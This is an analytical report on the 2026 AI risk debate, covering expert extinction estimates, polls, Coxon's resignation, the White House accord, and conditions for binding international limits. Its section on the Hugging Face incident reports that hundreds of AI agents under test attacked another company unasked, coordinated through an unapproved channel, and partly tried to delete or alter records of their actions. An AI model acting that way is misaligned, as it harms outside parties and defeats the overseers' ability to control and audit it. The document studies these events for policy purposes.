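Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI does most AI research. According to Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), Hinton, Bengio and 20 other scholars warned in autumn 2026 that a year of AI progress might soon fit into five weeks, which is about ten times the normal speed.

Experiments could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. If they take up 30% of research time and AI can't shorten them, a year's progress would still take about 16 weeks, even if AI did everything else instantly. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI would find ways to learn more from fewer experiments. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its performance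 on open-ended tasks. Mathematics is the best example of the first kind, and the mathematician Klainerman notes that success there doesn't show that general intelligence will keep accelerating on its own.

The Future of Life Institute's statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published in November, opens with "Experts agree", and its signatories agree that racing to build AI that improves itself is dangerous. The field as a whole has been less sure that such AI would greatly speed up technological progress. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked researchers about the argument that AI that did nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

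### Whether people can learn by trial and error

LeCun compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers made extremely safe over decades by testing and refining it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare it to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space differ, and nobody can retrieve the probe to fix a stuck valve. In their view, working with an AI that is too weak to escape gives engineers limited practice for handling one that could.

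These two comparisons lead to opposite policies even if everyone agrees on how often things go wrong. Suppose that each new generation of models has a 2% chance of a serious failure of control. If people can correct such failures, the first one will be expensive and will teach developers a great deal. If they can't, the chance of a permanent disaster over ten generations is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

So far people have been able to correct every failure of an AI model. Both sides expected this of the models built to date, so it does little to settle the argument. Better evidence would come from testing whether a control method that works on one generation of models still works, unchanged, on a much stronger one. The kind of resilience Kapoor and his co-authors want would help under either view, but far less against a system that was actively working around the defences.

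### Waiting for agreement

Governments limited CFCs and banned open-air nuclear tests while scientists still disagreed on important points. These cases give little support to some politicians' view that experts should agree before governments impose limits on AI.

The demand also rests on bad arithmetic. Suppose four in five experts think AI poses no risk of extinction, the fifth puts the risk at 10%, and a legislator cannot tell who is right. The legislator should then act as though the risk were about 2%. If a one-year worldwide delay removed just over a quarter of that risk, it would reach the earlier break-even of 0.55 percentage points, which includes lost medical benefits.

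Waiting to act makes more sense when better evidence will arrive before the harm does, but new evidence doesn't always lead people to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, some members of a forecasting panel took this as proof that dangerous abilities had arrived and expected governments to restrict releases soon. Others expected companies' restraint to replace government action.

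Disagreement about the remedy is a better reason for caution, because a government can do harm by choosing the wrong one. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance a ban would take depends on how many chips it lets people hold without monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares would require international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips, which would include many university departments. A limit that applied only to clusters of 100,000 chips would affect a few companies.

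Experts agree more about preparation. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning of a "real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress, but not to slow it yet. The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, who disagree about which measurement to use. But of 350 foreign-policy specialists whom the American think tank CFR surveyed, only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

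### What an insider's estimate is worth

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He gave the estimate after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026, and it concerns future models, since he considers current ones low-risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". Klainerman lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

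Spread evenly over time, 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, and 70% in three years is about 33% a year. Part of this gap comes from Williams's condition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that people use "doom" to mean anything from a permanent loss of power to the death of everyone. But the estimates differ too much to be trusted as measurements, and none of these people has published a calculation that others could check.

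The best argument for listening to these experts is that they have seen models the public hasn't and know how well efforts to control them are going. A city would close a bridge if its engineer gave it a 10% chance of collapsing. But the engineer can base that estimate on records of other bridges, and AI experts have no comparable records.

Selection is the most serious objection. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to take a job in AI safety, and the most frightened are more likely to speak to reporters. Surveys show how much the choice of people matters:

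| Who answered | Median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on the subject | 40–60% |

The Harvard figure, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), describes the audience before the event. The figure for safety leaders comes from 59 people at a summit on existential security. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* observed that researchers who worry about present harms and doubt that human-level AI is near would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

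Selection explains a high risk estimate more easily than it explains a change of mind. Paul Christiano had worried about AI for at least a decade when he said in September that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). He was already worried, so something other than selection must have changed his mind, whether new evidence or the mood among his colleagues. The 1,171 signatures are also hard to attribute to a few frightened people, though the statement is much milder than Hubinger's estimate.

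Incentives could distort the estimates in either direction. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asks whether the companies' calls for a slowdown are about safety or strategy. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt" and said that executives tone them down for the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story, other current and former employees also say their concerns are sincere and complain that their companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Employees who own shares stand to lose money if governments take their warnings seriously. Anthropic's plan to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" is weaker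 evidence of sincerity, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined predictions from a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate, so people alarmed about AI are not simply bad forecasters. But benchmark forecasts can be checked within a year, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

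Hubinger's estimate is therefore evidence, but much weaker than a measurement. It is poorly suited to a cost-benefit formula, but it is a good reason to send in outside evaluators, who could ask him what he has seen. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them, whereas scientists outside Exxon could study the climate for themselves.

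## How people and governments responded to the AI warnings of 2026

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate while backing a colleague who had just resigned. News of the resignation reached far more people than any earlier warning from inside the industry. Two weeks before, investigators had reported that hundreds of AI agents attacked another company without being asked to. By early December the warnings had drawn enormous attention and several promises, but no binding limit on what an American developer may build. That outcome counts against the common belief that governments will act once someone makes the danger plain.

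### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. The agents got into computer systems, but they injured nobody, and Hugging Face is still in business.

At first people thought only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, then sent a small team to OpenAI for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Their findings and OpenAI's own report came out on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). About 700 agents had taken part in the attack, which lasted six days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about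 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel the company had not approved. Some models also tried to delete or alter records of what they had done.

OpenAI's report left out the number of agents, though the company confirmed METR's figure, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Without METR, the public would probably still believe that only one or two agents were involved. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within weeks, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

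OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Most people had less reason to feel it that way, because there were no pictures of the attack, few people outside the industry had heard of the victim, and the full scale emerged weeks later in technical reports.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Two days later, his post on the social network X had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw it. Earlier warnings on X drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's post, which made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI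 in May 2024, had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026). The post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in 48 hours.

Coxon's warning was hard to dismiss because his colleagues supported it. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon had also left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he could not profit by exaggerating the power of its products.

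The story reached general news programmes within a day. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) presented it as one of several warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. A week later, the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune ran a Turkish news agency's report on American fears, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

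Forlini complained that Coxon had left people frightened without telling them what to do. Ozone campaigners, by contrast, could tell shoppers to buy a different deodorant.

### What changed in the polls

Pollsters had questioned Americans about AI all year, so answers from before and after the resignation can be compared. In the table below, the January figure is from a Fox News poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the March figure is from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll for the magazine The Argument. The other figures come from the pollsters themselves: YouGov (2026), Pew Research Center (2026), Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Quinnipiac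 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | People asked | Subject of the question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | voters | the pace of AI | 59% too quick | RealClearPolling |
| March | adults | AI's effect on their daily lives | 55% more harm than good | Bloomberg Government |
| 9–11 May | adults | the pace of AI development | 71% too fast | YouGov |
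| 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | human extinction because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| 22–28 June | adults | more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | Pew Research Center |
| 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | the pace of AI development | 64% too fast | Labow |
| Published 30 September | adults | AI's effect on their daily lives | 53% more harm than good | Quinnipiac University Poll |
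| Published 30 September | adults | future AI threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Quinnipiac asked about the same thing in March and September, so its two polls give the best comparison. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was lower in September than in May. Different organisations asked that question each time, so their methods may explain the fall, but the figures show no surge in concern.

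Fear of extinction has grown over a longer period. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. Between then and September 2026, the concerned share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and fell from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov had already found a rise in concern between March and June 2025, long before Coxon's post. A widening gap between the parties could make laws harder to pass, as it has on climate change.

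Poll results depend heavily on how questions are worded. The 73% who were concerned about human survival are not comparable with the 27% who thought extinction likely, because people often worry about things they don't expect to happen. Wording affects answers about policy just as much. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68% supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, including 63% of Republicans, Common Dreams reported. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted developers to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

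Data for Progress published its result the day after Coxon resigned, so it probably questioned most or all of those voters before they had heard of him. The support already existed but lacked urgency. In the June poll for The Argument, a quarter of all voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but did not rank it among their two most important issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Coxon's post seems to have drawn attention to a fear that many people already had, but no pollster appears to have asked the same question about priorities before and after it.

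### Why this warning spread

By September people had a concrete example of AI agents doing what Coxon feared. That can't be the whole explanation, because employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, also after news of the incident, and their letter drew much less attention. But in July the public knew of only one or two agents, and a man giving up his job makes a better story than a letter with 1,171 signatures.

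AI's results in mathematics may also have made superintelligence easier to believe in. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). These results impressed specialists, but it is hard to say how many other people noticed. OpenAI's much larger release of mathematical papers in October came too late to explain the reaction to Coxon.

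Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby. In one survey, 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict new data centres over the summer. Unease about AI itself was growing too. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup lets people say that the harm and good are equal.

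A less flattering explanation is that the post happened to catch on. Economists call one version of this an information cascade. Suppose each person has a private hunch about a danger that is right 60% of the time, and people announce their views in turn. If the first two say the danger is real, a third person with the opposite hunch should side with them, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same. A thousand people may then agree because of two hunches, and if the danger is not real, there is a 16% chance that the first two were both wrong. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe a related process, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so 150 million views are no evidence about the danger. The support of Hubinger and Benton counts for more, because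 they had seen the work themselves.

One case is not enough to separate these causes. When Leike resigned in 2024, there had been no comparable attack and little organised opposition to data centres, and AI had not yet solved famous mathematical problems. All of that had changed by September 2026. Sharma's resignation in February 2026 is the closest comparison, because anger about data centres was rising but the attack had not yet happened. The comparison is consistent with the attack having mattered, but luck could also explain the difference.

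### Congress and the United Nations

American politicians reacted within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". The bill that Data for Progress had asked about came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the political left. It would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted mandatory safeguards and a "comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Congress has not turned any of these demands into law.

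World leaders met at the UN General Assembly two weeks after the resignation. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" the next day, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the week's speeches but wanted laws, including licences for developers and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

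### The White House accord

The American government's main answer came on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

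1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and tries to make sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the problems they find.

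Banks use a similar arrangement, but they also have a supervisor who can fine them or close them. The accord has no legal force, and its text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

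The administration's case for voluntary rules rests mainly on rivalry with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. He also expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution and doesn't want to "stifle" it. On this view, companies know their systems better than any regulator could, and they need customers' trust. Huang told the meeting that "safety is how trust is earned".

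A voluntary accord has some advantages. The companies agreed to it in weeks, whereas a law would have taken months or years and might have been out of date by the time it passed. The board committees could also have more effect than they seem to, because directors who ignore an auditor's written warning may face shareholder lawsuits if something goes wrong. American fraud law similarly gave firms a reason to be honest about their Y2K repairs.

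But the accord doesn't say what a company must do if its auditor finds that the controls don't work, and no one outside the company can make it stop. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began attacking outside systems. The second layer would not prevent that kind of failure by itself, since an internal team can only report what it finds. Voters seem to have different priorities from the president. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

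### The November elections

Shortly before the midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Neither party was the obvious choice for these voters. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

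The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those that favoured safety rules did well, which may embolden legislators who had feared the industry's campaign spending.

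The new Congress meets in January 2027. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Trump could veto it, though, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had already accepted outside auditors in the White House accord, so their absence probably matters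 less than that of the two governments.

Guterres went further on 23 November, asking countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't force them to agree, and he is about to leave office.

### Laws that came before the alarm

The laws that most directly bind American frontier developers come from three states, and none was a response to the September alarm. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers.

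New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From January 2027, the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the attack, but legislators had started work on it earlier. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

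Illinois has made the accord's third layer compulsory for large developers. The state laws still don't restrict what a company may build, so they aren't binding limits in the strict sense.

### Attention, spending, promises and limits

| Response | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter on pacing | July 2026 | attention |
| OpenAI's stronger isolation of models under test | announced August 2026 | spending, amount unpublished |
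| Coxon's post and the press coverage | September 2026 | attention |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | September 2026 | attention, unless Congress passes it |
| Declaration by 22 countries | 21 September 2026 | voluntary promise |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | voluntary promise |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | voluntary promise |
| AI as an election issue | November 2026 | attention |
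| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | voluntary promise |
| Guterres's appeal for a global framework | 23 November 2026 | attention |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | signed 2025 to July 2026 | binding duties to disclose or submit to audits, but no limit on development |

Two kinds of binding restriction slowed some AI companies in 2026, for reasons other than the warnings. The November US rule on renting chips limits Chinese developers to keep them behind. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year, according to Lichtenberg, mostly before anyone had heard of Coxon. So far, residents' objections to their electricity bills have held up more computing power than fears of extinction have. But a company can often build the same data centre elsewhere, and the objectors are not concerned with whether its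 models are safe.

There is less evidence of new spending than of any other kind of response. OpenAI said it would isolate its test systems better and tighten their access to the internet, the kind of repair any company makes after a security failure. None of the governments involved announced a large new budget for AI safety in response to the attack or the resignation.

### Five months and twenty-eight months

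It is too early to conclude that the warnings have failed. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the ozone hole paper of May 1985. Less than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and 28 months will not have passed until November 2028. Five months after the ozone hole paper, governments had not agreed to cut CFCs either, and DuPont did not support international limits until almost a year later.

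The ozone negotiators, however, had signed the Vienna Convention two months before the paper appeared and had already planned talks on a protocol. Governments have no comparable treaty on advanced AI, so they have more left to do. To meet Guterres's deadline, they would need a framework within 16 months of the attack, which would mean working much faster than the ozone negotiators did after the paper.

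They also have less time, because a treaty signed in November 2028 would have to deal with systems far more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

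## What kind of event could bring binding limits

The amount of damage an event causes is a poor guide to how governments will respond. Accidents and scandals have often led to laws, and occasionally to treaties, but a few harmless events have changed more than some terrible ones. Even so, many people who work on AI policy expect governments to accept binding limits only after something worse than the attack of July 2026.

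### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments act on a problem after ignoring it for years. He described problems, solutions and politics as three streams that mostly develop separately. Problems compete for attention, specialists work on solutions, and the public mood and the people in office change for other reasons. Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

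A solution often has to be ready before a problem gets attention. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that attention usually moves on before anyone can design a remedy from scratch. Advocates therefore spend years revising a proposal until it is workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists, then wait for a problem to attach it to. Attention may also last only if politicians know that a solution exists. That could help explain why most voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity don't rank it among their main concerns.

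Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls these sudden calamities "focusing events". They make citizens and officials pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Suddenness greatly affects how much attention a problem gets. The deaths of about 40,000 people on American roads each year cause less alarm than a single plane crash would.

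In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland later criticized his early models for concentrating on the features of the event and leaving out the state of policy solutions and politics at the time.

Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law has passed or failed than before, because an analyst can then say that the streams met or didn't. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report complaints that researchers use Kingdon's terms loosely. The account is more useful for forecasting if someone checks, before the shock arrives, which solutions are ready.

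### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Instruments in the control room showed the valve as closed, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and the reactor partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Nobody detected any effect on their health.

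The accident still changed American rules on training, equipment and emergency planning. The commission also placed at least two full-time inspectors at every plant, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) attributes less of the change to the accident, because regulation was already tightening and companies had cancelled many planned reactors before it happened. Abroad, the accident hastened the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety review missions, which began in 1982, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes*. The missions visited only countries that invited them, and no treaty followed.

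A nearly harmless accident could have this much effect because a regulator with the power to order changes already existed. American AI developers have no equivalent regulator, which is one reason the attack of July 2026 led mainly to promises.

On 26 April 1986, an explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires countries to warn others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other sets up a system for providing emergency help. The warning convention took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Negotiators moved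 this quickly partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, after the tsunami of March 2011, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The agency's members responded with a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending a 1994 treaty on reactor safety so that older plants would have to meet newer standards, but in 2015 the treaty's members settled for a declaration that was also non-binding. Most of the harm had stayed in Japan, and upgrading old reactors would have cost other countries a lot of money, whereas the duty to warn neighbours had cost almost nothing.

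Even Chernobyl didn't bring an international limit on reactors. The 1986 conventions require countries to report accidents but let them build almost any reactor. The strictest limits were national. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided to do the same after Fukushima. A national ban on frontier AI would protect people less, because the danger could come from abroad.

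### Five conditions for international action

Comparisons of these accidents with ozone depletion and Covid-19 suggest that a shock is more likely to produce a treaty under five conditions:

1. An international institution that governments trust already exists.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main governments' interests are compatible.
5. A remedy is ready.

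These five conditions concern the circumstances in which a shock arrives, rather than features of the hazard itself, such as few producers or cheap remedies. Chernobyl met all five, whereas Three Mile Island did little harm even in the United States. Covid-19 spread worldwide and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. They adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States, after more than three years of negotiation.

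The evidence for these conditions is thin because people who study warning shots mostly cite the same five or so cases. Chernobyl is the only one in which a sudden disaster led to new binding treaties within a year. The Montreal Protocol took longer, and negotiations for it had begun before anyone reported the ozone hole.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) reaches a similar list from the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and the 2017 WannaCry computer attack. It adds that the harm should hit all the major powers about equally, so that none of them can blame another or see an advantage in it. Its best example is the financial crisis. Banks failed in many rich countries at once, and central banks and finance ministries were already used to working together. Almost nobody died in the crisis, but it still led to binding limits on a powerful industry. The Basel III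 rules, which national regulators turned into law, made banks hold more capital against losses.

The table below applies the five conditions to six possible AI events. The entries are rough judgements.

| Event | Existing institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Compatible interests | Ready remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by AI agents | partly | uncertain | yes | partly | partly |
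| AI-assisted biological attack | partly | uncertain | yes, if contagious | mostly | partly |
| Measured threshold crossed | no | yes | no | no | only if agreed beforehand |
| Evidence from insiders | no | yes, with documents | no | no | partly |
| Demonstration without harm | partly | yes | no | uncertain | no |
| Sharp economic shock | yes, in finance | uncertain | yes | partly | yes, for banks |

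### A cyberattack or an engineered disease

WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, is the nearest precedent for a large cyberattack by AI agents. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million, according to Chatham House. Britain reorganised its emergency response to cyberattacks, but hardly any international rules followed, because no institution had the authority to make them.

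After an attack by AI agents, blame would depend on whether a person had ordered it. If criminals had ordered it, governments would go after them, push companies to fix software faster and perhaps make AI developers check who their customers are. These measures would address only misuse. If the agents had acted without being told to, their developer would take most of the blame. Legislators might then require developers to isolate systems during testing and get permission before using powerful models internally, which would address part of the risk of losing control of AI.

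Investigators might struggle to tell these cases apart. Some of the models in the July attack tried to alter records of what they had done, a problem that investigators tracing fallout do not face. A developer would also have a reason to blame hackers, and its government might support that account to protect a national champion.

An AI-assisted biological attack would probably cause more fear than any other event on the list. The public would blame the attacker first and then the developer of the model the attacker used. Governments could respond by requiring companies that sell DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences, and by banning the release of open-weight models that can help design a pathogen. These measures would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

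It might also take years to prove that AI was involved. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, investigators publicly focused on the wrong scientist and did not name their final suspect until 2008. A developer can search its records for an attacker's questions, but nobody else has a record of what someone asked an open-weight model on a private computer. The treaty against biological weapons, in force since 1975, has no inspectors who could determine whether AI was involved.

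### Evidence without a disaster

A model could cross a danger threshold without the public noticing. Nobody would be to blame unless a developer had broken a promise, and OpenAI faced no penalty when it said it could not rule out having reached its own "critical" level. Crossing a threshold is therefore a poor focusing event, but it could still trigger a remedy that governments had agreed on beforehand. After 2008, for example, regulators began to score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank that passes a set score automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. An AI rule could work the same way, and it would address loss of control directly if it measured how much AI is speeding up its own development.

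Insiders could expose a scandal, provided they had documents to support their claims. For decades, the United States Public Health Service left syphilis untreated in hundreds of black men in Alabama to study the disease. In 1972 a former employee, Peter Buxtun, gave the story to a reporter. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and institutions that receive federal money now need a review board's approval for experiments on people.

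An internal memo showing that executives had ignored proof that a model was resisting control would be much harder to dismiss than Jacob Coxon's warning about AI, which was an opinion about the future. The public would blame those executives, and Congress would probably respond with outside evaluators, stronger protection for whistleblowers and penalties for concealment. Such rules could help against both dangers. But foreign governments might see the affair as an American scandal, so a treaty would be unlikely.

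A demonstration can also change the law without harming anyone. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. By January 1998, 19 European countries had signed a binding protocol against cloning people. That was much faster than the Montreal Protocol, although no industry depended on cloning people. No harm had crossed a border, so the five conditions can't all be necessary.

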